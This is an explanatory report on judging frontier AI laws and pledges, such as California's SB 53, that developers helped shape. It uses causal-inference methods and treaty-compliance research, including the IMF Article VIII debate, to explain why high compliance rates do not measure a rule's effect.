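# Endogenous adoption: judging AI rules that frontier developers helped to write

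## Frontier AI rules and the developers who helped write them

Frontier AI rules are the laws, official codes and public pledges that govern how companies build and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a *frontier developer*, though each law sets its own threshold. The rules began as voluntary pledges in 2023 and have since partly become binding law. Developers commented on drafts, lobbied over bills and decided which pledges to sign. The larger ones were already doing much of what the finished rules require.

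Economists call a cause endogenous when the thing it is meant to explain has helped to produce it. *Endogenous adoption* occurs when a rule's content, timing or membership depends on the conduct of those it covers, so the rule is not an independent cause of that conduct. Such a rule may still be a good one, but it is hard to evaluate because a developer that obeys it may be responding to the rule or simply carrying on as before.

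### A framework older than the law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a *safety framework*, a document on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic described much of the document as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years" and traced those practices to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy that dates from 2023.

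Suppose someone reviews Anthropic's first year under SB 53 and finds the company compliant. What would that finding show?

The reviewer's finding might show that the law worked, or equally that Anthropic did in 2026 roughly what it had done in 2024 and the law changed nothing. Anthropic argued for the law on the grounds that, by formalising practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow", SB 53 stops developers from quietly abandoning them once models become more capable or competition sharpens. If that is right, the law could have had a large effect in a year when nobody saw any change. The finding fits all three accounts because it records only what Anthropic did with the law in place.

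*Codification* means writing an existing practice into a law or an official code. The same clause can codify one company's practice and impose a new burden on another. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as developers with approaches similar to its own. A covered company with no framework would have had to create one from scratch to comply with the clause.

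*Baseline practice* is what a developer did before the rule applied and before anyone expected it. Anthropic's December 2025 framework appeared before SB 53 took effect but after the governor had signed it, so it cannot serve as a baseline. The company's 2023 policy is a much better candidate. A promise to follow a practice is also not a baseline. *What is California's AI safety law?*, from Brookings, describes much of the law as codifying practices that major companies "already claim to follow", and those claims need to be checked before the practices are treated as a baseline.

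The *counterfactual* is what the developer would have done over the same period without the rule. People often use the baseline as a stand-in for it, which assumes that nothing else would have changed. Anthropic rejected that assumption when it endorsed the law, arguing that without it developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This argument is not proof, since a developer has an interest in describing its preferred law as necessary. But it correctly focuses on the counterfactual, which nobody can observe directly.

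The *compliance rate* is the share of a rule's requirements that covered developers meet, as judged by an observer. The *effect of the rule* is developers' observed conduct minus what they would have done without the rule. If a hypothetical law has ten requirements and a developer meets all ten, the compliance rate is 100 per cent, whatever the developer would have done without the law. The effect is two requirements if the developer would have met eight anyway, zero if it would have met all ten, and six if competition would have led it to meet only four.

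Under SB 53, the developer also helps define what compliance means. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing the law, explains that California relies on companies to design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. A developer must therefore meet commitments that it wrote itself, and a modest framework is easier to follow than an ambitious one.

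A compliance rate also doesn't measure anything the rule doesn't require. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), announced a suit alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The dispute is about whether the testing was safe, and publishing every required document on time would not settle that.

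### The instruments and their dates

Seven instruments matter most here. The table gives their position in December 2026.

| Instrument | Date | Force | Whom it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Voluntary | Companies that signed, seven at first | From signing; a pledge without legal force |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary | Companies that signed, sixteen at first | From signing; a pledge without legal force |
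| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Binding | Providers of general-purpose models, among many others | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary route to showing compliance with the Act | Providers that sign | From signing, alongside the Act's duties |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Binding | Developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Since 1 January 2026 |
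| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | Binding | Large developers of frontier models, with a $500 million revenue threshold | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Binding | Same computing and revenue thresholds as California | A few duties from 1 January 2027, most from 1 January 2028 |

At the end of 2026, only two of the binding instruments, the EU Act and SB 53, impose duties on frontier developers. Evidence on the results of the American state laws therefore comes from one state and covers less than a full year.

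The three state laws are also closely related. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul wrote in a memorandum when she signed New York's bill that it lacked "adequate specificity", and the amendments she negotiated brought it into line with California's law. They also gave the state's Department of Financial Services power to write and enforce rules. The same negotiation produced the revenue threshold, replacing original text that defined covered developers by what they spent on computing, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

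Illinois then adopted the same core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Neither of the other two states requires one, as Latham & Watkins note in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois law takes effect in stages, which matters for any later evaluation. According to the National Law Review's timetable, Illinois will forbid false statements about catastrophic risk from January 2027, but will not require developers to publish a framework, report incidents or submit to an audit until a year later.

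All of this could still change. As of 2 December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Over the preceding year, federal attempts to override state laws consisted mainly of an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, which would be a statute if passed, is pending in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the bill's two lead sponsors is rewriting it to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one.

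California may go further on its own. CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that Governor Gavin Newsom released proposals in November that include emergency shutdown orders, mandatory independent testing and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, down from the current 15 days. None is law yet.

### Three ways that developers' conduct enters a rule

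Developers shape a rule's text, choose whether to join it, and comply before it applies. Each of these undermines a different piece of evidence. When developers influence the text, a high compliance rate is uninformative. When they choose whether to join, comparing members with non-members is misleading, and when they comply early, so is comparing conduct before and after the start date. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers only about five to eight companies, so one firm's lobbying, refusal or early compliance can change the overall result, and few similar firms remain outside the law for comparison.

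After Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in 2024, he convened a group of academics and other experts whose report became the basis for SB 53. Anthropic said in its comments on the draft report that many of the recommendations "already reflect industry best practices which Anthropic adheres to". Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill that followed lost some of its force after lobbying by the technology industry.

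The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists three advocacy groups as its sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The developers did not draft the law, but they influenced which provisions were added and removed.

A legislature looking for a workable standard will often copy one already in use, so the resulting law will match existing practice even if no company lobbied for it. The Future of Privacy Forum recounts in *California's SB 53* that the working group's report emphasised alignment with leading safety practices. In this field, those practices belonged largely to the companies that the law would cover. Finding no trace of lobbying therefore does not show that the law's content is independent of the developers.

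Developers' influence can continue after a law passes, since regulators must still decide how detailed a framework has to be and which incidents need attention. People with the expertise to advise on such questions move between developers and government. Among contributors to the Carnegie guide, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The guide discloses all three moves and states that they came after the contributors' work on it. The moves are not evidence of bad faith, but they do show how few people have this expertise.

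**Choosing whether to join.** The White House and Seoul commitments apply only to companies that signed them. The EU code is similar, but it offers an inducement to sign. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance with the Act by other means. This offer is most attractive to companies that already do most of what the code asks. If they sign and the others stay away, signatories will look better than non-signatories even if the code changes nobody's behaviour. The part of the gap that would exist without the rule is called *selection bias*.

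Binding laws leave companies less choice, but still some. Brookings notes that observers worry some companies might keep a training run just under SB 53's computing threshold, or arrange their business to stay below its revenue threshold. A company that did so would not be counted, and the compliance rate among the remaining companies could rise.

*Anticipatory compliance* means meeting a requirement early because a rule is expected. Anthropic's December 2025 framework is at least partly an example, since the company presented it as its means of complying with SB 53. A before-and-after comparison with 1 January 2026 as the dividing date would count the framework as something that existed before the law and attribute none of it to the law, although the law may well be why the document took the form it did. Moving the dividing date back to 2023 avoids that error but introduces another, because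 much besides the law changed in those years.

The later state laws will make this harder. A developer that has published a framework under SB 53 since January 2026 will probably already comply with much of New York's law when it takes effect, and with Illinois's framework requirement a year later. Brookings thinks companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, and the National Law Review advises businesses to build a single compliance framework for all three states. Older pledges overlap with these laws too. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists the Seoul commitments as related to the framework that the company uses for SB 53. A high compliance rate in New York in 2027 could therefore reflect the New York law, the California law, a promise made in Seoul or a company policy from 2023. The effect of the Illinois audit requirement is easier to isolate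 because neither of the earlier state laws requires an audit.

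## Why a high compliance rate does not measure a rule's effect

At any given time a developer is either under a rule or not, so an evaluator sees the developer's behaviour in only one condition. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He described a model, credited to the statistician Donald Rubin, that gives every person or organisation two possible responses, one with the treatment and one without, and defines the treatment's effect as the difference between them.

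For one developer and one requirement, such as publishing a safety framework, let Y(1) be the developer's conduct with the rule in place and Y(0) its conduct over the same period without the rule. In the simplest version, each is 1 if the developer meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The rule's effect on that developer is Y(1) − Y(0). The compliance rate is the average of Y(1) over all covered developers and requirements, so calculating the effect also requires information about Y(0) from another source.

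Holland also stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. SB 53, for example, may have a modest effect compared with no law and a negative one compared with the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Two people who agree on every fact about the law's first year could still disagree about its effect because they are comparing it with different alternatives. Here the alternative is always the absence of the rule.

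People get around the problem every day by making assumptions. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch turned it on, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. They would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself beforehand. Holland called this assumption temporal stability, meaning that what happens without the treatment does not depend on when one looks. Any comparison of a developer before and after a rule relies on this assumption. It can't be tested, because that would require observing what the developer would have done without the rule.

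### What the gap between signers and refusers contains

The other common approach is to compare different developers over the same period. For a voluntary code, that means comparing companies that signed with companies that did not. Write E[Y | signed] for the average conduct of the signers and E[Y | not signed] for that of the others. Signers are under the code, so their observed conduct is Y(1), and the observed conduct of the others is Y(0). The gap between the groups is therefore

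E[Y(1) | signed] − E[Y(0) | not signed].

Now subtract and add the same quantity, E[Y(0) | signed], which is how the signers would have behaved had there been no code. Rearranging gives

E[Y | signed] − E[Y | not signed] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | signed] + (E[Y(0) | signed] − E[Y(0) | not signed]).

The first term after the equals sign is the average effect of the code on the companies that signed it. The term in round brackets is selection bias, the difference that would have existed between the two groups without the code. The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever the numbers are, but it does not show how to measure either term.

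*The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter on causal inference, illustrates the identity with hospitals. In a 2005 American survey, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the previous year averaged 2.79, and those who hadn't averaged 2.07. Poorer health before admission is a likelier explanation for the gap than harm done by hospitals. The chapter points out that this earlier difference in health can bias the comparison enough to hide a real benefit from treatment.

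With AI codes, the bias is probably in the opposite direction, because signing is easiest for companies that already do what the code requires. But the hospital pattern is also possible. A company with a poor safety record might sign to repair its reputation. A company with strict internal policies might refuse because it objects to one unrelated clause, and that single refusal could reverse the direction of the bias.

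The identity also assumes that the code did not change the conduct of companies that stayed out. If a refuser copies the signers' published frameworks, or its customers begin to expect one, an evaluator no longer observes its Y(0). In that case the code has improved both groups, and the gap between them understates the code's effect.

### Always-compliers and the developers a rule changes

Averages hide the fact that a rule affects some developers and leaves others where they were. Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed sorting people by the pair of values they would show, one under each treatment. For a single requirement that a developer either meets or fails, the sorting works as follows:

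- An *always-complier* would meet the requirement with or without the rule.
- A changed developer meets it with the rule and would not have met it otherwise.
- A never-complier fails it either way.

The remaining case is a developer that would meet the requirement voluntarily but fails it once it becomes law. Analysts usually assume that such cases don't exist. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, called a version of this assumption monotonicity and noted that it is fundamentally untestable. The assumption seems reasonable for the express requirements of an AI law, but the law could still lead developers to drop other commitments. Because SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to delete specific promises that the statute doesn't require, and the compliance rate would not reflect those deletions.

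Setting aside the leftover combination, the compliance rate is the share of always-compliers plus the share of changed developers, while the effect is the share of changed developers alone. The compliance rate therefore gives only an upper limit on the effect. If it is 90 per cent, the effect could be anywhere from zero to 90 percentage points.

An evaluator cannot observe whether a developer changed its behaviour because of the rule or would have complied anyway, since both kinds of developer comply. In a randomised experiment, researchers can at least estimate how many there are of each. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for researchers, describes a case in which 10 of the 100 people in the control group take the treatment anyway and 10 per cent of the treatment group do not take it. Because people were assigned at random, both proportions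 should hold in both groups, which leaves 80 per cent whose behaviour depends on the assignment. Evaluators cannot make this estimate for AI laws, because no legislature assigns them to developers by lottery.

The experimental literature still helps show whose conduct an effect describes. Imbens and Angrist discuss a study that used the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate how military service affected men's earnings. The estimate applies to men who would have served with a low lottery number and stayed out with a high one, not to men who would have enlisted whatever their number. In the same way, an always-complier may deserve credit for thorough safety work, but that work isn't part of the rule's effect, because the company would have done it anyway.

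The label describes how a developer responds to a particular requirement. One company might publish a framework even without a law requiring it, but report incidents only because a law compels it to. The label can also stop applying over time, since a company that would have kept up a practice voluntarily in 2026 might not have done so in 2028.

### When drafters set the standard by existing practice

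So far we have treated the rule as fixed before developers encounter it, like a drug in a trial. But when drafters copy existing practice, the standard depends on the distribution of Y(0), which is what an evaluator is missing.

Suppose drafters could rank developers by how detailed their risk assessments would be without a rule, and had to choose a minimum level of detail. If they choose a level that 80 per cent of developers would reach anyway, their choice alone ensures that the compliance rate is at least 80 per cent and the effect is at most 20 percentage points. If they choose a level that only 20 per cent would reach, compliance could be anywhere between 20 and 100 per cent, and the effect could be as large as 80 points. In general, when a share *p* would meet the standard anyway, the effect is the compliance rate minus *p* and can be no larger than 1 − *p*.

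It follows that ranking rules by their compliance rates will tend to put the least ambitious ones on top.

Political scientists have had this argument about treaties. By the early 1990s, a group of scholars whom critics called the managerial school had found that states generally keep their international agreements with little enforcement. They concluded that persuasion, technical help and openness were better tools than punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted most of the findings but rejected the conclusion. They argued that states comply because most of the treaties they write require little more than what they would have done anyway.

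They explained the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that an orchestra short of rehearsal time will choose easier music. Until she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can learn very little about the cuts from her count. States choose treaties in much the same way, and few will spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

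The *depth* of an agreement corresponds to the difficulty of the music. Downs and colleagues wrote that depth is, in principle, the share of all the possible gains from cooperation that an agreement captures. Because nobody knows what perfect cooperation would look like, they proposed defining it in practice as how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a pollution treaty, that is the required pollution level compared with the level there would have been without the treaty. Depth describes what a treaty requires, which may be quite different from what it achieves.

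This definition still contains a counterfactual, which they suggested replacing with either the state of affairs when the parties signed or a projection of the trend up to that point. The choice can matter a great deal. If developers had been adding a new safety practice every year, a law requiring one more would look deep compared with the position at signing but shallow compared with the trend.

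By this standard, several famous arms treaties were shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing levels and let both sides add submarine-launched missiles. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The paper also cites a study that found the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. The paper adds that most of the cuts came before ratification, but this is weaker evidence than the rest, since a company may cut early because it expects a treaty.

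Downs and colleagues also had a theory of why shallow agreements are so common. In their model, two countries are better off if both lower their tariffs, but each is tempted to cheat, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. In a numerical example that starts from tariffs of 100 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Governments that don't want to punish one another will therefore settle for modest treaties and then keep them. If frontier developers meet SB 53's requirements without the state ever seeking a penalty, we can't infer that they would meet a much stricter law as readily.

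The argument has limits, some of which Downs and colleagues stated. They called their measures of depth crude. They conceded that the argument would carry little weight if, as their opponents assumed, most important regulatory problems gave the parties little reason to cheat. They also acknowledged that some deep treaties had worked without much enforcement. The START treaty, for instance, cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent, but the Soviet Union, whose past behaviour would have been the baseline, had since ceased to exist.

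A rule with high compliance can also have a large effect. Until 1978, international rules on oil pollution limited what tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at several times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the equipment was expensive and reduced cargo space. Hardly any owners would have fitted the tanks voluntarily, so the rule changed their conduct substantially. An evaluator can infer this only because the cost of the equipment gives a good idea of Y(0), what owners would have done without the rule.

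### Compliance and effectiveness in international law

Lawyers distinguish compliance from effectiveness. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) defined compliance as conformity between behaviour and a legal rule, and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule induces desired changes in behaviour. Saying that a rule is effective is therefore a causal claim, while a party can be compliant whatever its reasons for acting. This report uses "effect" in nearly the same sense as his "effectiveness". His definition is deliberately modest, since a rule can change behaviour without solving the problem that prompted it.

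His clearest example is whaling. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect but the quotas had almost no effect. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data, so even the compliance was partly fictional. This is a separate weakness of compliance rates, and it matters wherever the parties themselves supply the evidence.

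Compliance can also be accidental. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, their pollution collapsed too, which put them in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties. Raustiala warned against judging from compliance at a single moment, because the pollution was likely to return with economic growth.

He also described the reverse case, in which a rule has a substantial effect even though few people obey it. Most drivers on American motorways exceed the speed limit. But when Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists travelling above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent within months, although some of them may have been out-of-state drivers attracted by the change. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet federal air-quality standards, but the number of days a year it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as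 many as 180 in the late 1980s to an estimated total of under 60 in 1999, probably in part because of the Clean Air Act.

These cases show that scoring conduct as 0 or 1 loses information. The earlier result that a rule's effect can't exceed its compliance rate holds only for that kind of score. If a developer that used to report no safety incidents now reports every one, but a week after the legal deadline, its compliance rate for that requirement is zero, even though the law has changed its conduct considerably.

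Raustiala linked his distinction to depth, or how much change a treaty requires. A shallow treaty is almost by definition ineffective. A deep one may be effective, but states may also ignore it. Someone evaluating an AI rule therefore needs to know both how far its requirements went beyond existing practice and whether developers changed what they did.

Raustiala himself distinguished treaties from domestic statutes. States have to consent to a treaty, so they can hold the standard down to a level that they will all meet, or delay joining until they are ready, as some governments do before accepting the currency obligations in Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement. A domestic legislature can impose a rule on an unwilling minority. This difference makes treaties a somewhat weaker model for SB 53, since no developer could veto it or decline to be covered while remaining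 above its thresholds. It matters much less for the White House pledges, the Seoul commitments and the EU code, because companies chose whether to sign. Even for SB 53, the difference affects only who is covered, since California's legislators were free to set a standard far beyond existing practice and largely did not.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that five developers are invited to sign a voluntary code with four requirements. Developers A, B, C and D sign, and E refuses. Before anyone signed, A and B already met all four requirements, C met three and D met two, so together the signers met 13 out of a possible 16. A year later they meet all 16. E met one requirement before the code and still meets one.

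An evaluator who looks only at the later date will find 100 per cent compliance among signers and 25 per cent at the company that refused, a gap of 75 percentage points. But the signers were at 81.25 per cent before the code existed, so 56.25 points of the gap were already there. The remaining 18.75 points come from three items that changed, one at C and two at D.

The percentage-point rise produced by those three items depends on what else is in the code. A requirement is *demanding* if at least one covered developer did not meet it at baseline. Suppose all four signers already met two of the requirements, so the three missing items fell under the other two. On the demanding requirements alone, signers went from 5 of 8 items to 8 of 8, a rise of 37.5 points. If the drafters had added four more requirements that every signer already met, the same three changes would have raised the total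 from 29 of 32 items to 32 of 32, or about 9 points. Easy requirements reduce the measured change but leave the final compliance rate at 100 per cent.

The 18.75 points are the effect of the code if the signers would not have changed without it, but they might have changed anyway. The table keeps every observation the same and varies only what would have happened without the code. It assumes throughout that the code had no influence on E.

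| Without the code | Items signers would have met | Effect on signers | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers would have stood still | 13 of 16 | 18.75 points | 56.25 points |
| Signers would have added two of the three new items anyway | 15 of 16 | 6.25 points | 68.75 points |
| Signers had adopted two of the old items only because they expected the code | 11 of 16 | 31.25 points | 43.75 points |
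| As in the row above, and signers would also have dropped two more old items | 9 of 16 | 43.75 points | 31.25 points |

In each row, the effect and the selection bias add up to the observed 75 points. If the signers would have adopted two of the new practices anyway, the before-and-after figure of 18.75 points is three times the true effect. If they had adopted two practices early and competition would have pushed them to abandon two others, the same figure is less than half the true effect. An evaluator cannot tell from the compliance record which row is correct, and needs other evidence, such as dated company policies or the conduct of similar firms that the code could not have influenced.

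The raw gap of 75 points overstates the code's effect in all four rows, because the signers would have outperformed E even without the code. With a different refuser, the gap could understate the effect. Suppose that E had met all four requirements from the start and refused to sign because it disliked the code's copyright terms. After a year, everyone would be at 100 per cent and the gap would be zero. If the signers would have stayed at their starting level without the code, it raised their compliance by 18.75 points, but a selection bias of minus 18.75 points would hide that effect from an evaluator who compared the two groups.

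## Evidence from treaties and industry programmes

Since 2000, political scientists have argued over how much of a real gap between countries that sign a treaty and countries that don't is the treaty's effect and how much is selection bias. Their test case is Article VIII of the agreement that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and oversees the international payments system. The case resembles AI rules in one important way, because the Fund urged members to accept the article's obligations once they had already removed the restrictions it forbids.

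### A duty accepted after compliance

Article VIII forbids governments from restricting payments for current international transactions, such as imports, shipping charges, interest and money that workers send home. If an importer owes money abroad, the country's monetary authorities have to make the foreign currency available. Governments are sometimes tempted to refuse, because restrictions conserve foreign currency in a crisis and can serve a development plan that favours exports over imports.

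Many founding members could not have met this duty at once, so the drafters made it voluntary. Under a transitional clause, Article XIV, a new member can keep its existing restrictions indefinitely. It can accept Article VIII at any time but cannot later withdraw its acceptance. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, explained that the Fund offers no direct reward for accepting and has used its formal penalties very sparingly.

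The Fund influences when a country signs. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reports that the Fund uses annual consultations to press members to cut their restrictions, and usually raises Article VIII only after they have done so. Its Executive Board prefers members not to sign until they have removed most or all of their restrictions, and has been fairly successful in getting them to wait. Countries therefore tend to comply with Article VIII before they are bound by it.

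The data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Countries that had signed restricted payments in 350 of their 1,354 observations (26 per cent), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76 per cent) for countries that had not. The raw gap is 50 percentage points.

### Simmons's estimate of the treaty's effect

Simmons argued that signing changes conduct by putting a government's reputation at stake. Article VIII gives investors and traders a clear standard for judging a country, and regular consultations with the Fund make the country's policies easier to see. Breaking the promise should therefore harm a government more than reversing an ordinary policy. On this account, most enforcement comes from markets, since investors can take their business to a more predictable country. Simmons found that countries using the Fund's credit were more likely to restrict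 payments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Fund enforced the rule through its loans.

She estimated the effect with a logit model, a type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. The model compares signatories with non-signatories in similar measured circumstances, including growth, balance of payments, reserves and the volatility of their terms of trade. It also accounts for how long each country had gone without restrictions, because countries that have gone several years without them rarely reimpose them.

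With those conditions held equal, a country under the transitional clause had an 87 per cent probability of restricting payments and a signatory had a 69 per cent probability, a difference of 18 points. The effect peaked at about 27 points two years after a country's last restriction and had almost disappeared by the sixth year. Five years after the last restriction, the probability was only 5.8 per cent without the commitment and 3.5 per cent with it, so a treaty could prevent few further restrictions.

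Simmons acknowledged in a footnote to the article that Article VIII status is endogenous and that her model does not account for this. The usual correction requires an instrument, something that influences whether a country signs but affects its payment policy only through signing. Simmons saw no obvious way to construct one, and she cited a reviewer's suggestion that the economic controls probably dealt with the problem.

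Her other defence was that the commitment is permanent. Over thirty to fifty years, a government is bound to meet circumstances that it did not foresee when it signed, so continued compliance is unlikely to reflect only its original intentions. This argument is reasonable, and it is a reason to look at the years when the promise is hard to keep. But it isn't conclusive, because a government that strongly believes in open markets might resist restrictions in a crisis even if it had never signed.

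### Von Stein's case for screening

Von Stein arranged the same data by the number of years before and after each country signed. The share of future signatories restricting payments fell from 70 per cent to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signature. It kept falling immediately afterwards, then rose somewhat about two years later. A comparison that began at the signing date would miss most of the change. Even decades before they signed, countries that eventually did so had also restricted payments less than countries that never signed.

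She then found that measured economic conditions could not explain the early fall. Under the same conditions, countries that would sign within four years were significantly less likely to restrict than other non-signatories, and statistically indistinguishable from countries that had already signed.

Countries may have signed because they had already liberalised, or they may have liberalised early because they planned to sign and wanted a good record by then. Von Stein preferred the first explanation, partly because the Fund promoted liberalisation first and the legal commitment afterwards. She also pointed out that countries restricted less in the year of signature than in later years, which would be odd for a government building a reputation. And if countries had liberalised only to prepare for the treaty, future signatories should not have looked different from other countries long before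 signing.

Those reasons are strong evidence of selection, but they do not rule out preparation. A country that had been unusually open for decades could still have removed its last few restrictions because it intended to sign.

Von Stein was more concerned about causes that the data did not record. For example, a country's leaders might come to share the IMF's economic views, remove restrictions, and sign the treaty a few years later. Their change of mind would explain both decisions, but because the data doesn't record it, an ordinary regression would attribute its effect to the treaty.

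Her solution adapted a method developed by the economist James Heckman. It estimates three equations together:

1. The signing equation gives each country a tendency to sign, made up of measured conditions and a remainder *u* for everything unmeasured.
2. The signatories' equation gives each country that has signed a tendency to restrict payments, again with an unmeasured remainder.
3. The non-signatories' equation does the same for countries that have not signed. Von Stein kept the two groups separate because restricting payments breaks a promise in one group and not in the other.

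The method then estimates the correlation, ρ, between *u* and the remainder in each restriction equation. If a country signs although its measured conditions made signing unlikely, something unmeasured must have pushed it towards signing. If such countries also restrict less than their measured conditions predict, the same hidden factor is probably responsible for both, and ρ will be negative. If ρ is zero, hidden motives do not distort an ordinary regression. The regression exaggerates the treaty's effect if ρ is negative and understates it if ρ is positive.

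Von Stein estimated ρ, which can range from −1 to 1, at −0.53 for signatories, and this estimate was highly significant. For non-signatories she estimated it at −0.34 but could not rule out zero. She thought the difference made sense because the Fund could discourage unready countries from signing but could not compel ready ones to sign, so the signatories were more uniform than the countries that stayed out.

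Finally, she estimated how signing would have changed the average non-signatory's probability of restricting payments. She calculated that probability with the non-signatories' equation and again with the signatories' equation, keeping the country's characteristics the same, and took the difference.

It came to 13 points in the first year after a country had liberalised and almost nothing after that. She attributed between 31 and 95 per cent of the ordinary model's estimate to selection bias, depending on the time since the last restriction. She concluded that Article VIII worked mainly as a screening device. Investors could learn something from a signature because reaching the point of signing was demanding enough to deter governments that did not intend to comply.

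Von Stein thought the Fund's main contribution was to encourage the policies that made countries ready to sign. That would be a real effect of the Fund, even if the legal promise added little. Someone evaluating an AI law must also choose whether to measure the effect of the statute or the government's overall influence. The statute's effect could be small and the overall influence large if government pressure had already persuaded developers to adopt the practices the statute later required.

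### The reply by Simmons and Hopkins

Simmons and Hopkins replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They agreed that countries do not sign at random, and argued that markets would have no reason to believe promises made at random. Governments give something up when they sign and are worse off if they later break the promise, so those that expect to comply are the most likely to sign. But even a government that expects to comply may be tempted to restrict payments in a crisis, and the promise can then hold it back. A treaty can therefore both screen and constrain governments, so evidence of screening does not show that the constraint is absent.

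They also disputed von Stein's treatment of the years before signature. They argued that if governments removed restrictions because they were about to make a binding promise, that anticipatory compliance was part of the treaty's effect. Simmons's original estimate might even have been too low, since it left this out. The argument is sound about what counts as an effect, but it does not show how much of the early liberalisation the treaty caused, which was the point in dispute.

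A country can sign only once, so von Stein wanted her signing equation to use only information from the years up to and including signature. To do this, she added a variable that equals one in every later year and zero otherwise. Only signatories can have a value of one, so a value of one predicts signing perfectly. The standard fitting procedure then has no best estimate, because a larger coefficient always fits slightly better. Simmons and Hopkins found 1,232 observations where the estimated probability of signing was above 0.999999. They concluded that the estimator was inconsistent, meaning that it would not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data, and that this alone was reason enough to reject her results.

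Those 1,232 observations are nearly as many as the 1,288 signatory observations in von Stein's model. When a model treats signing as certain, a country's signature provides no information about its hidden motives. Her estimate of ρ for signatories therefore probably depends almost entirely on the few dozen observations from the year of signature. The Fund's entry requirement kept restrictions unusually low in that year, so the negative correlation may partly reflect the requirement.

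Simmons and Hopkins also objected more generally that models of this type depend heavily on assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed, which nobody can check directly. It helps to include variables that affect restrictions only through signing. Von Stein's signing equation had some extra variables, but she gave no theoretical reason to think they met this condition.

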